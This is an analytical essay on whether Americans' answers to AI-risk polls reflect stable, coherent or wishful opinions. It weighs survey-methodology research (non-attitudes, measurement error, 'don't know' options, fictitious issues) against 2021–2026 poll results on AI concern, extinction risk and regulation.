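# Do people mean what they tell AI pollsters? Stability, coherence and wishful thinking in public views of AI risk

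## The question, and how people come to answer survey questions

Pollsters ask members of the public how they feel about artificial intelligence (AI), what they expect from it and what they want governments and companies to do about it. Many questions concern jobs or daily life. Others concern advanced AI, meaning systems that can act on their own and perhaps outdo people at most tasks, and whether such systems could threaten human survival. Large majorities in the United States say they are worried. How to interpret such answers is an old problem. Since the 1960s, political scientists have argued over whether people who answer survey questions are reporting an opinion they already hold or making one up on the spot.

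Current poll results do not obviously fit together. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of US adults released in September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Yet when given four options for what AI companies should do, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. In the same poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Yet in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, only 41% of Americans said that federal AI regulation would not go far enough, while 27% feared it would go too far.

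These answers don't strictly contradict each other. A person may think extinction is unlikely, still worry about it, and prefer a slower pace to a halt. The 86% were expressing a wish, while the 41% were making a forecast about Washington. But similar percentages could come from respondents who had never thought about the issue and agreed with whatever sounded careful.

Whether respondents hold settled beliefs or improvise their answers matters to anyone who cites a poll in an argument about AI law. In September 2026, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* put that figure directly above a US senator's call for mandatory safeguards and testing. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) lists advocacy and drafting regulation among the main uses of such research. If respondents' beliefs are settled, an advocate of regulation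 can fairly claim their support, and a politician who ignores them takes a risk. But support based on improvised answers may vanish once people see a law's drawbacks. The same doubt applies equally to polls in which people expect great benefits from AI.

*Is popular rule possible?*, a Brookings essay on political psychology and democracy, offers a middle possibility. It accepts that citizens have meaningful values and beliefs but denies that these are complete and coherent enough to produce definite preferences. On that view, people could really be worried about AI without favoring a particular policy.

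### Stable, coherent, or hopeful

A stated view is the answer a person gives to a survey question, whatever lies behind it. Someone who distrusts stated views about AI may doubt that they are stable (would the person give the same answer next month?), coherent (does the answer connect with what else the person believes?), or free of wishful thinking (does the person believe it because it would be nice if it were true?). People often raise these doubts together, but one can be justified when the others are not.

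Suppose a man has said for five years that AI will cure cancer and never get out of hand, mainly because he finds the alternative unbearable. His view is very stable, but it is wishful. His neighbour finished a book about AI last weekend. She now thinks that companies cannot fully control which goals a system picks up in training, expects more capable systems to resist correction for that reason, and so wants a treaty to limit training. Her beliefs form a coherent model because each one constrains the others and the policy she favours, but a good rebuttal next month might still overturn them all. Her brother has disliked everything about AI since the first chatbots and will agree that it is dangerous in any way a pollster mentions. His view is stable too, but he answers every question from a general feeling that AI is bad.

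### Converse on constraint and non-attitudes

Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, supplied the vocabulary that most later work uses. He defined a belief system as a set of ideas and attitudes bound together by some form of constraint. Static constraint is how well an observer can predict a person's other views from one of them, such as an American's opposition to expanding Social Security. Dynamic constraint is whether a change in one belief requires a change in another. For example, a person who becomes convinced that engineers can reliably control advanced AI systems should grow less worried about extinction and less keen on a pause, while her opinion about AI and jobs might stay the same.

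In Converse's account, logic explains little of why people's beliefs go together. American adults who wanted more government welfare services tended to be more insistent on cutting taxes. Most constraint is social: people absorb from politicians, writers and friends which ideas go with which, often without learning why. For example, he expected a very large majority of Americans to have picked up the idea that Communists are atheists, but few to be able to explain it. This makes correlations between answers harder to use as a test of coherence. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern about that outcome rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals after 2023 and barely moved among conservatives. Liberals may have reasoned their way to this concern or learned that people like them now worry about AI.

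A questionnaire can create some of the coherence it measures. Converse described an experiment in which the psychologist McGuire scattered the parts of a few syllogisms through a long questionnaire for students, without pointing out that they belonged together. When the students filled it in again a week later, their answers contradicted each other less.

In 1958, Converse put similar policy questions to candidates for Congress and to a national sample of the public. The average association between answers on two domestic issues was 0.53 among the candidates and 0.23 among the public, where 0 means no association and 1 means a complete one. For a domestic issue paired with a foreign one, the averages were 0.25 and 0.11. So the candidates' answers on a domestic and a foreign issue, such as housing and foreign aid, were on average slightly more closely linked than the public's answers on two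 domestic issues.

Ordinary people may still have connected beliefs, but in individual combinations that cancel out in an average. Converse saw that a panel study, in which researchers question the same people more than once, could check this, because meaningful beliefs should stay stable over time. On a typical issue, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, usually about two years apart, compared with the 10 expected from coin tosses. He estimated that about 18 congressmen in 20 would have taken the same side again, but he had no panel of politicians and inferred this from how closely their answers matched their votes.

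More telling was the pattern over three interviews. Answers from the first predicted answers at the third as well as answers from the second did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the older answer should have been the worse guide. Converse explained the pattern with what he called a black and white model. A share *p* of the public holds a fixed opinion, and everyone else answers at random, giving what later writers call non-attitudes. With a two-sided question and a fair coin, the proportion who give the same answer twice is

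*p* + (1 − *p*)/2.

Setting this equal to 13/20 gives *p* = 0.3, so seven in ten respondents would have no opinion on the issue. If the fixed opinions also split evenly, the correlation between two interviews is *p*, however far apart the interviews are, because the coin tossers' two answers are unrelated and everyone else gives the same answer both times.

The figure of seven in ten is only an illustration, and the evidence for the strict form of the model is narrow. The model fitted almost perfectly on one question, about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power. Converse had picked that question because it was abstract and no recent event had given people reason to change their minds. The model fitted the other issues less well, which Converse attributed to a small number of people who had really changed their minds. A question about superintelligent machines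 is at least as remote from daily experience, but events could more easily change people's views on it.

Converse also found that party loyalty was far more stable than any opinion on policy, which suggests that people's feelings about a visible object last longer than their views on what to do about it. In the same way, someone might like or dislike "AI" for years while their views on licensing change from one interview to the next. Converse also pointed out that an unstable answer cannot correlate strongly with anything, even a perfectly stable answer. Low stability is therefore evidence against a coherent model, but high stability does not establish one, as the brother who dislikes everything about AI shows.

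Politicians may not reason as coherently as the comparison suggests. Coppock and Green (2022) found dynamic constraint lacking even in a sample of political elites. They suggest that elites' opinions look tidy because other people are more likely to scold them for inconsistency. If so, giving coherent answers can be a social skill, and it would be odd to expect the public to show a kind of reasoning that professionals do not.

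### The reply that the questions are at fault

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, estimated how much of the variation in answers came from vague questions and response categories. He applied the estimates to the principal earlier study and concluded that nearly all the inconsistency in its answers came from this vagueness rather than from the respondents.

The reasoning treats each answer as a fixed position plus an error that is fresh at every interview. The correlation between two interviews then equals the share of the variance that comes from real positions:

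correlation = Var(position) / [Var(position) + Var(error)].

If errors make up half the variance in answers, the correlation between two interviews is 0.5 even when nobody has changed their mind, and it stays the same however far apart the interviews are. Converse's most striking finding, that the first interview predicted the third as well as the second did, therefore also fits a public in which everyone has a stable opinion but reports it with error. Panel correlations alone can't distinguish this public from one in which a minority has opinions and the rest answer at random.

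Converse had anticipated the complaint. He wrote that his questions were the ones politicians were fighting over, so difficulty in answering them was itself informative. He also looked at people who had raised a particular controversy unprompted in their interviews, and their answers to the same survey questions were much more stable than those of the full sample. This is good evidence that interest matters, but weaker evidence that uninterested people have no opinions, since someone who already follows the debate presumably finds a vague question easier to interpret.

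The case for blaming unstable answers on bad questions looks fairly strong for AI, because the word covers so much. Dreksler and colleagues list the varied and changing meaning of "AI" among the basic obstacles to studying opinion on it. A respondent who thinks of a homework chatbot in March and of military drones in September may give two different answers without any change of mind. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking several questions on one theme and averaging the answers. If the averages are much more stable than the single answers, people had an underlying opinion, since averaging random answers would not reveal one.

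### Answers from whatever comes to mind

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, found both accounts unsatisfactory. They thought Converse's claim was too extreme for all but the most abstract issues. They objected to the measurement-error account because "error" made up half or more of the variance in typical questions and nobody had explained what it consisted of. They also had to account for unstable answers in their own evidence. In interviews six months apart in 1980, only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer about relations with Russia or the level of government services, when about 30% would have done so by chance.

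Their model starts from the "consideration", a reason for favouring one side of an issue. They proposed that most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues, and answer a question by averaging the ones that are salient at that moment. Which ones are salient is partly chance, but those the person has thought about recently, including any that earlier questions brought up, are more likely to be.

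One survey respondent, a teacher, emphatically wanted more government spending in May because of a crisis in education. In June the teacher wanted spending cut because government was too big, and did not mention schools. The teacher clearly had opinions, but the same question brought different topics to mind each time, and it is hard to tell which answer was the true one.

To apply the model to AI, suppose that 60% of the things a woman could recall about AI are worrying and 40% are reassuring. If one comes to mind at each interview, she gives a worried answer 60% of the time and repeats her first answer at the second interview with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, barely better than chance. If 90% of her considerations are worrying, the probability is 0.82, and it rises to about 0.95 if she has thought about AI enough to recall three at once. Unstable answers can therefore come from people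 with mixed views as well as people with no views, and the two groups look alike in a panel.

You can tell them apart by asking people what they were thinking. Zaller and Feldman did this in a 1987 study that interviewed 457 people in May and 360 of them again in June, about job guarantees, aid to Black Americans and government services. When interviewers asked people right after an answer what they had been thinking, between 36% and 48% showed some ambivalence, depending on the issue. When interviewers made people stop and think before answering, about 75% did. The direction of the thoughts people reported right after answering correlated with their answers at 0.67 or more on every issue. For thoughts collected before the answer, the correlations were mostly around 0.4, so some of the higher correlation must come from people justifying what they had just said. Zaller and Feldman did not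 regard the correlations as proof that the thoughts had caused the answers.

The model also explains why context changes people's answers. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to let Communist reporters into the United States, but the share rose to 73% among those first asked about letting American reporters into Russia. The model has a known gap, however. Zaller later acknowledged that his 1992 book had overlooked attitudes that political leaders do not shape and cannot easily change.

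### Steady percentages and unsteady people

Aggregate stability means that the percentages in a population stay much the same from poll to poll. Individual stability means that the same person gives much the same answer when asked again. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 50% of US adults felt more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025 and 52% did in June 2026. These figures show aggregate stability, but they could have been the same even if a large part of the public had changed their answers in opposite directions between the polls.

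In a hypothetical poll, 1,000 people answer yes or no to whether AI worries them. Of these, 300 have a settled view, and 240 of the 300 are worried. The other 700 answer at random, which adds about 350 worried answers and brings the total to 59%. If the pollster repeats the poll, the random answers will seldom shift the total by more than three points, so the result will again be about 59%, even though only 65% of individuals give the same answer as before. Random answers therefore don't push the total in a consistent direction from one poll to the next, but they do pull it toward 50%, so the poll shows only a modest majority worried when 80% of the people with a settled view are.

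If the coin is loaded so that it comes up "worried" 70% of the time, the poll reports 73%, even though only 24% of this invented population has a settled worry. Quinnipiac University's poll found the same figure for concern about human survival. A sample of 100,000 would still give 73%, with a smaller margin of error, because errors that people share do not cancel. Many things can load the coin, including a phrase in the question, the order of the options or a frightening week of news. (Quinnipiac's release presents its poll as following warnings about rogue AI agents.) Hope can load it the other way. If everyone lowers their estimate of the chance of disaster by ten points because the thought is unpleasant, the average will be ten points too low in every poll, and repeating the poll will never reveal the error.

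Pollsters rarely try to count the people without a view. Moore (2011), in *Contemporary Issues with Public Policy Polls*, describes one attempt, a poll on bicycle lanes in New York that asked people how upset they would be if the decision went against them. When those who would not much mind were counted as having no opinion, a majority of the city was unengaged and the rest split about evenly. Two ordinary polls at roughly the same time had found overwhelming support for the lanes and only 6% or 7% without a view. The test is rather strict, since people can hold an opinion without being upset if they lose, but the gap is large enough to make 86% support for AI safety standards hard to interpret on its own.

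### What each hypothesis predicts

People answering a survey question about AI risk may be drawing on a coherent model of the issue, expressing a general feeling, answering without a real opinion (a non-attitude), or engaging in wishful thinking, which is believing something is more likely because one wants it to be true. We would expect the available kinds of evidence to look different in each case.

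| Evidence | Coherent model | General feeling | Non-attitude | Wishful thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated polls | Views move when relevant events occur | All AI questions move up or down together | Flat percentages, set by the answer format | A lasting tilt towards the hoped-for outcome |
| Wording experiments | Small effects if the meaning stays the same | Tone matters, technical detail does not | Large effects; opinions even on invented issues | Answers shift when the outcome becomes more attractive |
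| Interviews | People explain how and why something would happen | The same good or bad impression behind every answer | Little to report, or a different topic each time | Reasons amount to hopes |
| Fit between answers | Specific fears go with the matching policies | One good–bad scale accounts for most answers | Weak links everywhere | Wishes predict expectations, even at equal knowledge |
| Panels | The same person repeats specific views | Overall rating lasts, specific views waver | Little better than chance, after any interval | Stable while the wish lasts |
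| Persuasion experiments | An argument moves the beliefs connected to it | Any good or bad news moves everything | Erratic shifts that soon fade | Good news moves people more than bad |
| Tests of optimism | Gaps between own and others' risk have reasons | Those who like AI see less risk for everyone | No consistent direction | Own risk too low, desired outcomes too likely |

The table has no column for Zaller's model because the model describes how people arrive at an answer, and a person with any of these habits of mind could arrive at one that way. It has no column for vague questions either. Vague questions can make a coherent respondent look like a coin tosser in the panel row, and they can weaken every link in the row on fit.

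Some cells separate the hypotheses poorly. Flat percentages are consistent with nearly all of them. A correlation between liking AI and expecting good results from it is consistent with both general feeling and wishful thinking. To separate those two, a researcher has to change what people want, or what they feel, and see whether their expectations change too. A respondent can also fit more than one column. The same person might have a worked-out view about AI and her own job, a vague dislike of the companies, and no opinion on whether an advanced system would resist being switched off.

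## What repeated polls show across years and wordings

Most evidence on public views of AI comes from repeated cross-sections, in which a pollster asks a new sample the same question each time. Many organisations now run such polls, each with its own wording, so readers can compare results across questions as well as years.

Roser (2026) compared five 2026 surveys of US adults in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, published on the research site Our World in Data. All five used probability samples, which are drawn at random from the population. The surveys came from Pew Research Center, Gallup, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and Ipsos (2026). ABC News reported the results of the Ipsos survey, which questioned 2,545 adults, in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data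 centers* (2026). All five surveys found more people with a negative view of AI than with a positive one, but the size of the gap varied a great deal.

| Survey | What people judged | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | Whether more AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | AI's impact on the US over the next 10 years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
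| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | Whether AI will do more harm or more good in their day-to-day life | 55% | not offered | 34% |
| ABC News, October | Whether AI is bad or good for society | 57% | not offered | 42% |

Gallup, which also offered a middle answer, found 9% with a positive view.

Much of the variation is linked to whether the poll offered a middle answer. When it did, more than a third of people chose that answer and at most 18% chose the positive one. When it didn't, the positive share was 34% or 42%. The negative share differed less. Pew therefore found nearly six concerned people for every excited one, while the ABC poll found fewer than three people calling AI bad for every two calling it good. If the questions were otherwise equivalent, most of Pew's middle group would lean positive when pressed, and "more than five to one" would describe the public poorly. But Pew asked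 about a feeling, Quinnipiac about people's own lives and Ipsos about society, so it would take a randomised experiment to show how much the format contributes.

Pew's question also makes people weigh concern against excitement, though some feel both. When Quinnipiac asked about each separately in March 2026, 80% were at least somewhat concerned and 35% at least somewhat excited, so at least 15% were both, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). About a week later, YouGov (2026) let people tick any words that described their feelings about advances in AI, and 47% ticked "concerned" while 54% ticked "cautious". People may agree that they are concerned when an interviewer offers only that word, but prefer a milder one when given a list.

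Roser's title is a little too strong, because some questions do get favourable answers. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 web survey in which 45% agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 35% agreed that it would make life worse. Respondents had first read a description of AI that mentioned medical research and music recommendation apps. Yet in the same survey, 49% rated AI very or extremely risky for society, and only 26% rated it very or extremely beneficial.

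In 2023 the choice of question made an even bigger difference. Monmouth University described AI that January as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of Americans expected more good than harm, while 41% expected more harm. In April the think tank Rethink Priorities asked a similar question and estimated 48% for more good and 31% for more harm. It could not identify the cause, but suspected that Monmouth's description had made people imagine something hostile. Rethink Priorities had also offered more levels of good and harm to choose from, which probably led fewer people to pick the middle answer. Because the results differed so much between two pollsters within three months, the public probably hadn't reached an overall verdict. The closer agreement among the 2026 surveys is some evidence that it now has.

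### Changes since 2021

Pew Research Center has asked six times whether people feel more concerned or more excited about AI. The share who felt more concerned was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then rose to 52% in August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Over the same period, the share who felt more excited fell from 18% to 9%. Pew changed the wording after the first poll, which began with a short definition and used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs". The new wording can hardly explain the 2023 jump, because the December 2022 poll already used it and got almost the same result as the year before.

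OpenAI had released ChatGPT about two weeks before the December 2022 poll, so most people first heard about such systems, and the later warnings about them, between that poll and the next. The jump therefore looks like a response to events, which counts against the idea that the answer format alone determines the percentages. It doesn't rule out non-attitudes, since a change in the tone of the news could also sway people who have no opinion.

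Pew's results were flat after 2023 partly because its question gives people who are already more concerned than excited no way to report further alarm. In Quinnipiac University's polls, by contrast, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share expecting more good fell by only four points, while the share giving no answer fell from 18% to 11%, so many of the new pessimists may have had no view before. The results had changed little by September 2026, when 53% expected more harm and 34% more good.

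If people judged everything about AI by one general feeling, their answers to different questions should rise and fall together. Quinnipiac's polls roughly fit this pattern. Between April 2025 and March 2026, opinion became more negative on education, jobs, regulation and how open businesses are about their use of AI. The changes ranged from 3 points on business openness to 14 points on jobs, where the share expecting fewer opportunities rose from 56% to 70%.

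Other polls fit the idea less well. Two Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, taken four months apart in 2026, found that opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within sampling error. Pew found a smaller contrast. The share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% to 71% between August 2024 and June 2026, while general concern moved by one point. So people seem to distinguish at least some concrete questions, such as whether they want a data centre nearby, from their overall opinion of AI.

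Rethink Priorities has repeatedly asked US adults how much they worry in their daily lives about AI's effects on them and on society. In April 2023 it estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all. That estimate had fallen to 56% by early 2025, only slightly lower than in the second half of 2024.

### From concern to belief

In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 73% of respondents said they were concerned when asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Roser restates this concern as a belief, writing that most Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

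Being concerned about an outcome is different from expecting it. Rethink Priorities pointed out that "concerned" in an earlier YouGov question could refer to how probable people think an outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. People can worry about an outcome they think unlikely, and someone who thinks disaster likely but has stopped worrying could answer "not so concerned". Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially" also covers outcomes people think very unlikely.

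Several pollsters have asked about the risk more directly. The London firm Public First did so for Politico in September 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) covers another poll, a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument.

| Survey | Subject of the question | Answers |
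|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Concern that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |
| The Express Tribune, on Politico's poll, September 2026 | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| ABC News, October 2026 | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
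| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Extinction caused by AI within 50 years | 22% moderately likely or more |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Extinction caused by AI within 10 years | 9% moderately likely or more |

Roser's sentence is defensible if "a risk" means any chance above zero. The 73% may even be too low, because some of the unconcerned would probably accept that a small chance exists. But if "a risk" means that catastrophe is reasonably likely, answers to the more direct questions suggest a figure closer to a third.

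The 2026 answers form a sensible order, with fewer people accepting stronger statements: 63% see at least a moderate risk, 37% at least a significant one, 33% a high one, and 27% call extinction likely. People with graded beliefs would answer this way, but so would people who have no definite belief and spread their answers across whatever scale the pollster offers. A YouGov poll from early 2023 supports the second explanation. In it, 46% were concerned that AI might end the human race and 44% called this at least somewhat likely, so people may have been treating two different questions as one. Rethink Priorities asked about a limited time period and got much lower figures.

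People can also worry about survival without fearing that AI will escape human control. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 52% said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported, also in September, that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The two results are compatible if many people fear both but consider misuse the bigger danger.

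### Support for a halt depends on the alternative

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast and 8% thought it was moving too slowly. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too quickly" (76% to 54%).

It is harder to say how many want development to stop. The CBS poll found that Americans want to slow it down but not stop it. In other polls from June to September 2026, support for some kind of halt ranged from 21% to 63%:

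- 21% of likely voters preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to mandatory safety standards, in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).
- 30% of adults chose a stop in Quinnipiac's poll, where they could also choose to slow down.
- 48% told Public First that AI is "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue.
- 63% of the AI Policy Institute's voters preferred the same temporary ban when the alternative was no regulation at all.

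Support for a halt rises as the alternative becomes less appealing to a cautious person, so these figures may reflect a fairly steady preference. Someone who most wants safety standards, but prefers a ban to unregulated development, would reject the ban in the first question and choose it in the last.

In the AI Policy Institute's questions on local data centres, support for a ban varied with the alternative offered. When voters could choose between banning data centres and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose to allow them. When the alternative was data centres with safety rules, 38% chose the identically worded ban and 47% chose the regulated centres. Voters also preferred regulated centres to unregulated ones, by 73% to 6%.

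A population with completely fixed preferences could produce all three results. Suppose that voters rank the options as follows:

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | Ban | Regulated | Unregulated |
| 19% | Regulated | Ban | Unregulated |
| 15% | Regulated | Unregulated | Ban |
| 6% | Unregulated | Regulated | Ban |

Another 7% prefer regulated centres to a ban but are unsure about the other pairs, and 15% are unsure about everything. In this invented population, the ban beats unregulated centres by 57% to 21% and loses to regulated ones by 38% to 47%, exactly as in the survey. Regulated centres beat unregulated ones by 72% to 6%, one point off the reported figure. The 19-point fall in support for the ban comes entirely from the people in the second row, and nobody has to change their mind between questions.

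This makes a sensible comparison possible, but doesn't prove that voters made one. A voter would be inconsistent if they preferred a ban to unregulated centres, unregulated centres to regulated ones, and regulated ones to a ban. Counting such voters would require each person's answers to all three questions, not just the totals. The totals do show that "57% want to ban local data centres" is incomplete unless it also names the option that people turned down.

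The Institute also asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% to 78%, and the Institute concludes that it persists across framings. That is fair, but the questions differ in substance as well as wording. For example, 78% preferred mandatory standards to no regulation, 71% supported mandatory safety testing before release, and 59% supported national-security testing of the most capable models. Safety testing had the support of 72% of both Democrats and Republicans, but more Republicans than Democrats supported the national-security version, by 65% to 56%. Voters were evidently responding to differences between the questions, though perhaps only to the words "national security".

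Not all the pairings were balanced. In the one that produced the 78%, the option for standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and stopping AI from evading human control, while the option for no regulation put all responsibility for illegal activity on users. Worded that way, the second option was unlikely to do well. The Institute argues for AI regulation and wrote and reviewed the questions itself.

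The sample is also a weakness, because the AI Policy Institute used opt-in web panels, which people choose to join. Roser left such polls out of the comparison and gives an example of how badly they can go wrong. One opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the question to its randomly recruited panel, only 3% did. The Institute gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, and in 2023 it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions, with similar results. This is some reassurance about the panel, but not about whether the questions were fair.

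The Institute's results by age are more worrying, because surveys with probability samples found the opposite pattern that year. The share of the Institute's voters who were more concerned than excited rose from 41% among those under 35 to 73% among those 65 and over. In Annenberg's survey, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to affect the country badly, against 30% of those 65 and over, and in the ABC poll the youngest adults were the most likely to call AI bad for society. The Institute's sample may not be the cause, since the questions differ and Rethink Priorities also found older people more receptive to statements about AI's risks. Still, I would not base an argument about young voters on the Institute's figures.

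### Worry and priority

People can worry about something without ranking it high. Other polls from spring 2023 found high levels of concern about AI, but few people chose it when Rethink Priorities asked them that April to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war came first with 42%, and AI came last of the five specific causes with 4%, behind climate change, an asteroid impact and a pandemic. Each person could pick only one cause, so the other 96% were not necessarily dismissing AI.

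Three years later, AI still ranked low as a political issue. In The Argument's 2026 poll, only 6% of voters named it as one of their top two issues, although 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. Jain reports that 25% of voters held this belief but left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2% who held it and named AI, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among all other voters, the rate was between 5% and 6%. Rounding makes both rates approximate, but expecting extinction seems to have made voters hardly any more likely to name AI as a top issue, which means there was very little of what Converse called constraint between the belief and the priority.

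Many of the 27% may not have meant it in any strong sense, or they may have meant it but seen no use in voting on it. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. A Minnesota truck driver who took part talked about the *Terminator* films and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it", according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The Argument's question, as Jain reports it, also had no time limit, so a voter who expects a disaster in 2090 might still put rent first. Jain thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until AI affects their lives, and that opinion could then move quickly.

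### Trends in totals and changes in people

To compare its surveys, Rethink Priorities used the probability of superiority, which is the chance that a random respondent from the later survey reports more worry than a random respondent from the earlier one. Ties count as half, so 0.5 means no overall change. The figure for early 2025 was 0.59 compared with April 2023 and 0.51 compared with the second half of 2024. Rethink Priorities interprets the comparison with 2023 as the share of adults who would report more worry than they themselves would have in 2023, which turns a trend across fresh samples into a claim about individuals.

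But the statistic compares different people, so it can't show how many individuals changed their views. If everyone had worried "a little" in 2023, and 18% had since moved up to "a fair amount" while nobody else changed, it would also be 0.59. If half the population had become much more worried and the other half much less, swapping places, it would be 0.5 even though everyone had changed.

Pew's flat trend is open to the same doubt. Annenberg's two surveys are a partial exception because 1,241 people answered both. Those people's expectations about AI's impact on the country correlated at 0.64 over about four months.

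## Experiments on question wording, answer format and pretended knowledge

Published polls differ in too many ways to show how any single feature of a question affects the answers. An experiment can isolate one feature by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of a question. Some researchers have also asked about things that do not exist. Nobody can have a settled view of an invented law, so anyone who supports or opposes one is giving a non-attitude.

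### Opinions about things that do not exist

Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, asked people about three made-up public affairs issues, and a substantial number offered opinions. The researchers concluded that the main cause was pressure to answer, created by how interviewers asked the questions and handled "don't know" responses. Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys*, report that about 30% to 50% of people gave such opinions in telephone studies from the early 1980s.

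Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious Issues Revisited*, found a lower share in Britain, where between 10% and 15% of people supported or opposed an invented bill. About a fifth to a quarter chose the question's middle answer, perhaps to avoid admitting ignorance. People who knew more about politics were less likely to give an opinion, but those who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give one, especially if the interviewer had just asked about their interest. A pollster who counts only respondents who say they follow AI closely could therefore get a larger share of invented opinions.

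Andersen and colleagues ran their own study online in Germany in 2019. They showed 1,288 people the names of 14 organisations, six of them invented, and asked whether their opinion of each was mostly positive or mostly negative. A random half of the sample also saw a "don't know" button. The rest could skip a question by clicking "continue", but nobody told them so.

| Invented organisation | Positive, no "don't know" button | Negative, no "don't know" button | Positive, with the button | Negative, with the button |
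|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Court | 69% | 17% | 48% | 15% |
| Coastal Aid Agency | 65% | 13% | 32% | 9% |
| Prague Energy Transition Initiative | 43% | 22% | 14% | 8% |
| World Space Agency | 39% | 20% | 14% | 7% |
| German Nuclear Forum | 33% | 33% | 12% | 12% |
| Herbert Schmaar Foundation | 23% | 17% | 3% | 4% |

Without the button, about 85% of people had an opinion of the Environmental Court, compared with about 40% for the Herbert Schmaar Foundation, whose name doesn't indicate what it does.

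Researchers explain such answers in two main ways. Converse's explanation is that people without a view answer at random. Sturgis and Smith favour the other explanation, that people guess what the unfamiliar thing probably is and give their sincere opinion of that. In their study, Labour supporters were more likely than others to back an invented agricultural trade bill, perhaps because they took it to be about aid to poorer countries. In an AI poll, an answer about "licensing frontier models" still reveals something about a person's attitude to regulating technology if they guessed what the phrase meant, but nothing if they answered at random.

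Andersen and colleagues argue that an uneven split, such as the 69% to 17% for the Environmental Court, could come from careful guessing or from a habit of agreeing with whatever an interviewer puts forward. They therefore recorded how long each answer took. Working out what an unknown organisation might do should take longer than picking an answer at random, so if people were guessing carefully, opinions should have been more common among the slower answers.

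Instead, the probability that a person gave an opinion fell by about one percentage point for each extra second they took beyond their usual pace. People who were a second slower on average were three or four points less likely to give one. Yet respondents had clearly read the names, since they gave opinions on some far more often than on others. Andersen and colleagues conclude that people do react to the content, but only after a glance, in which they notice a word such as "environmental" and base their answer on it. Such an answer is closer to a general feeling than to a random choice.

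The timing evidence is weaker than it looks. Nine in ten answers took less than 5.25 seconds, which left few slow ones to study. Andersen and colleagues also found that opinions became more common again among the slowest respondents. Searching your memory for an unfamiliar name takes time too, so an honest "don't know" could be slow even if the people who gave opinions had thought about them.

### What a "don't know" option changes

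The German "don't know" button cut the share of people with an opinion by more than 20 points for every invented organisation, and by 43 points for the Prague initiative. It had much less effect on which side led. Positive opinions outnumbered negative ones for the same four organisations in both groups, and the German Nuclear Forum split evenly in both. The lead changed only for the Herbert Schmaar Foundation, from 23–17 to 3–4, and the second gap is small enough that it could easily be chance. So one side leading in every format does not prove that people know anything about the subject.

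Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested the same "don't know" option on real issues with 4,810 American adults from an online panel. Respondents were asked whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and a randomly chosen group could also answer "don't know". Those without the option skipped only 10 of 19,240 questions. Those with it declined to give an opinion 15% of the time, ranging from about 6% on the easiest issues to 38.5% on whether to keep the federal estate tax. One respondent who had chosen "don't know" on that tax later got the question again without the option, and wrote to the researchers that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

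When people could answer "don't know", average support for the policies fell from 67.3% to 58.8%, and three of the eight policies lost majority support. But among people who gave an opinion, the balance between support and opposition moved by only about one point on average, which could be chance, and by at most about three points on any one issue. Offering the option therefore rarely changed which side led.

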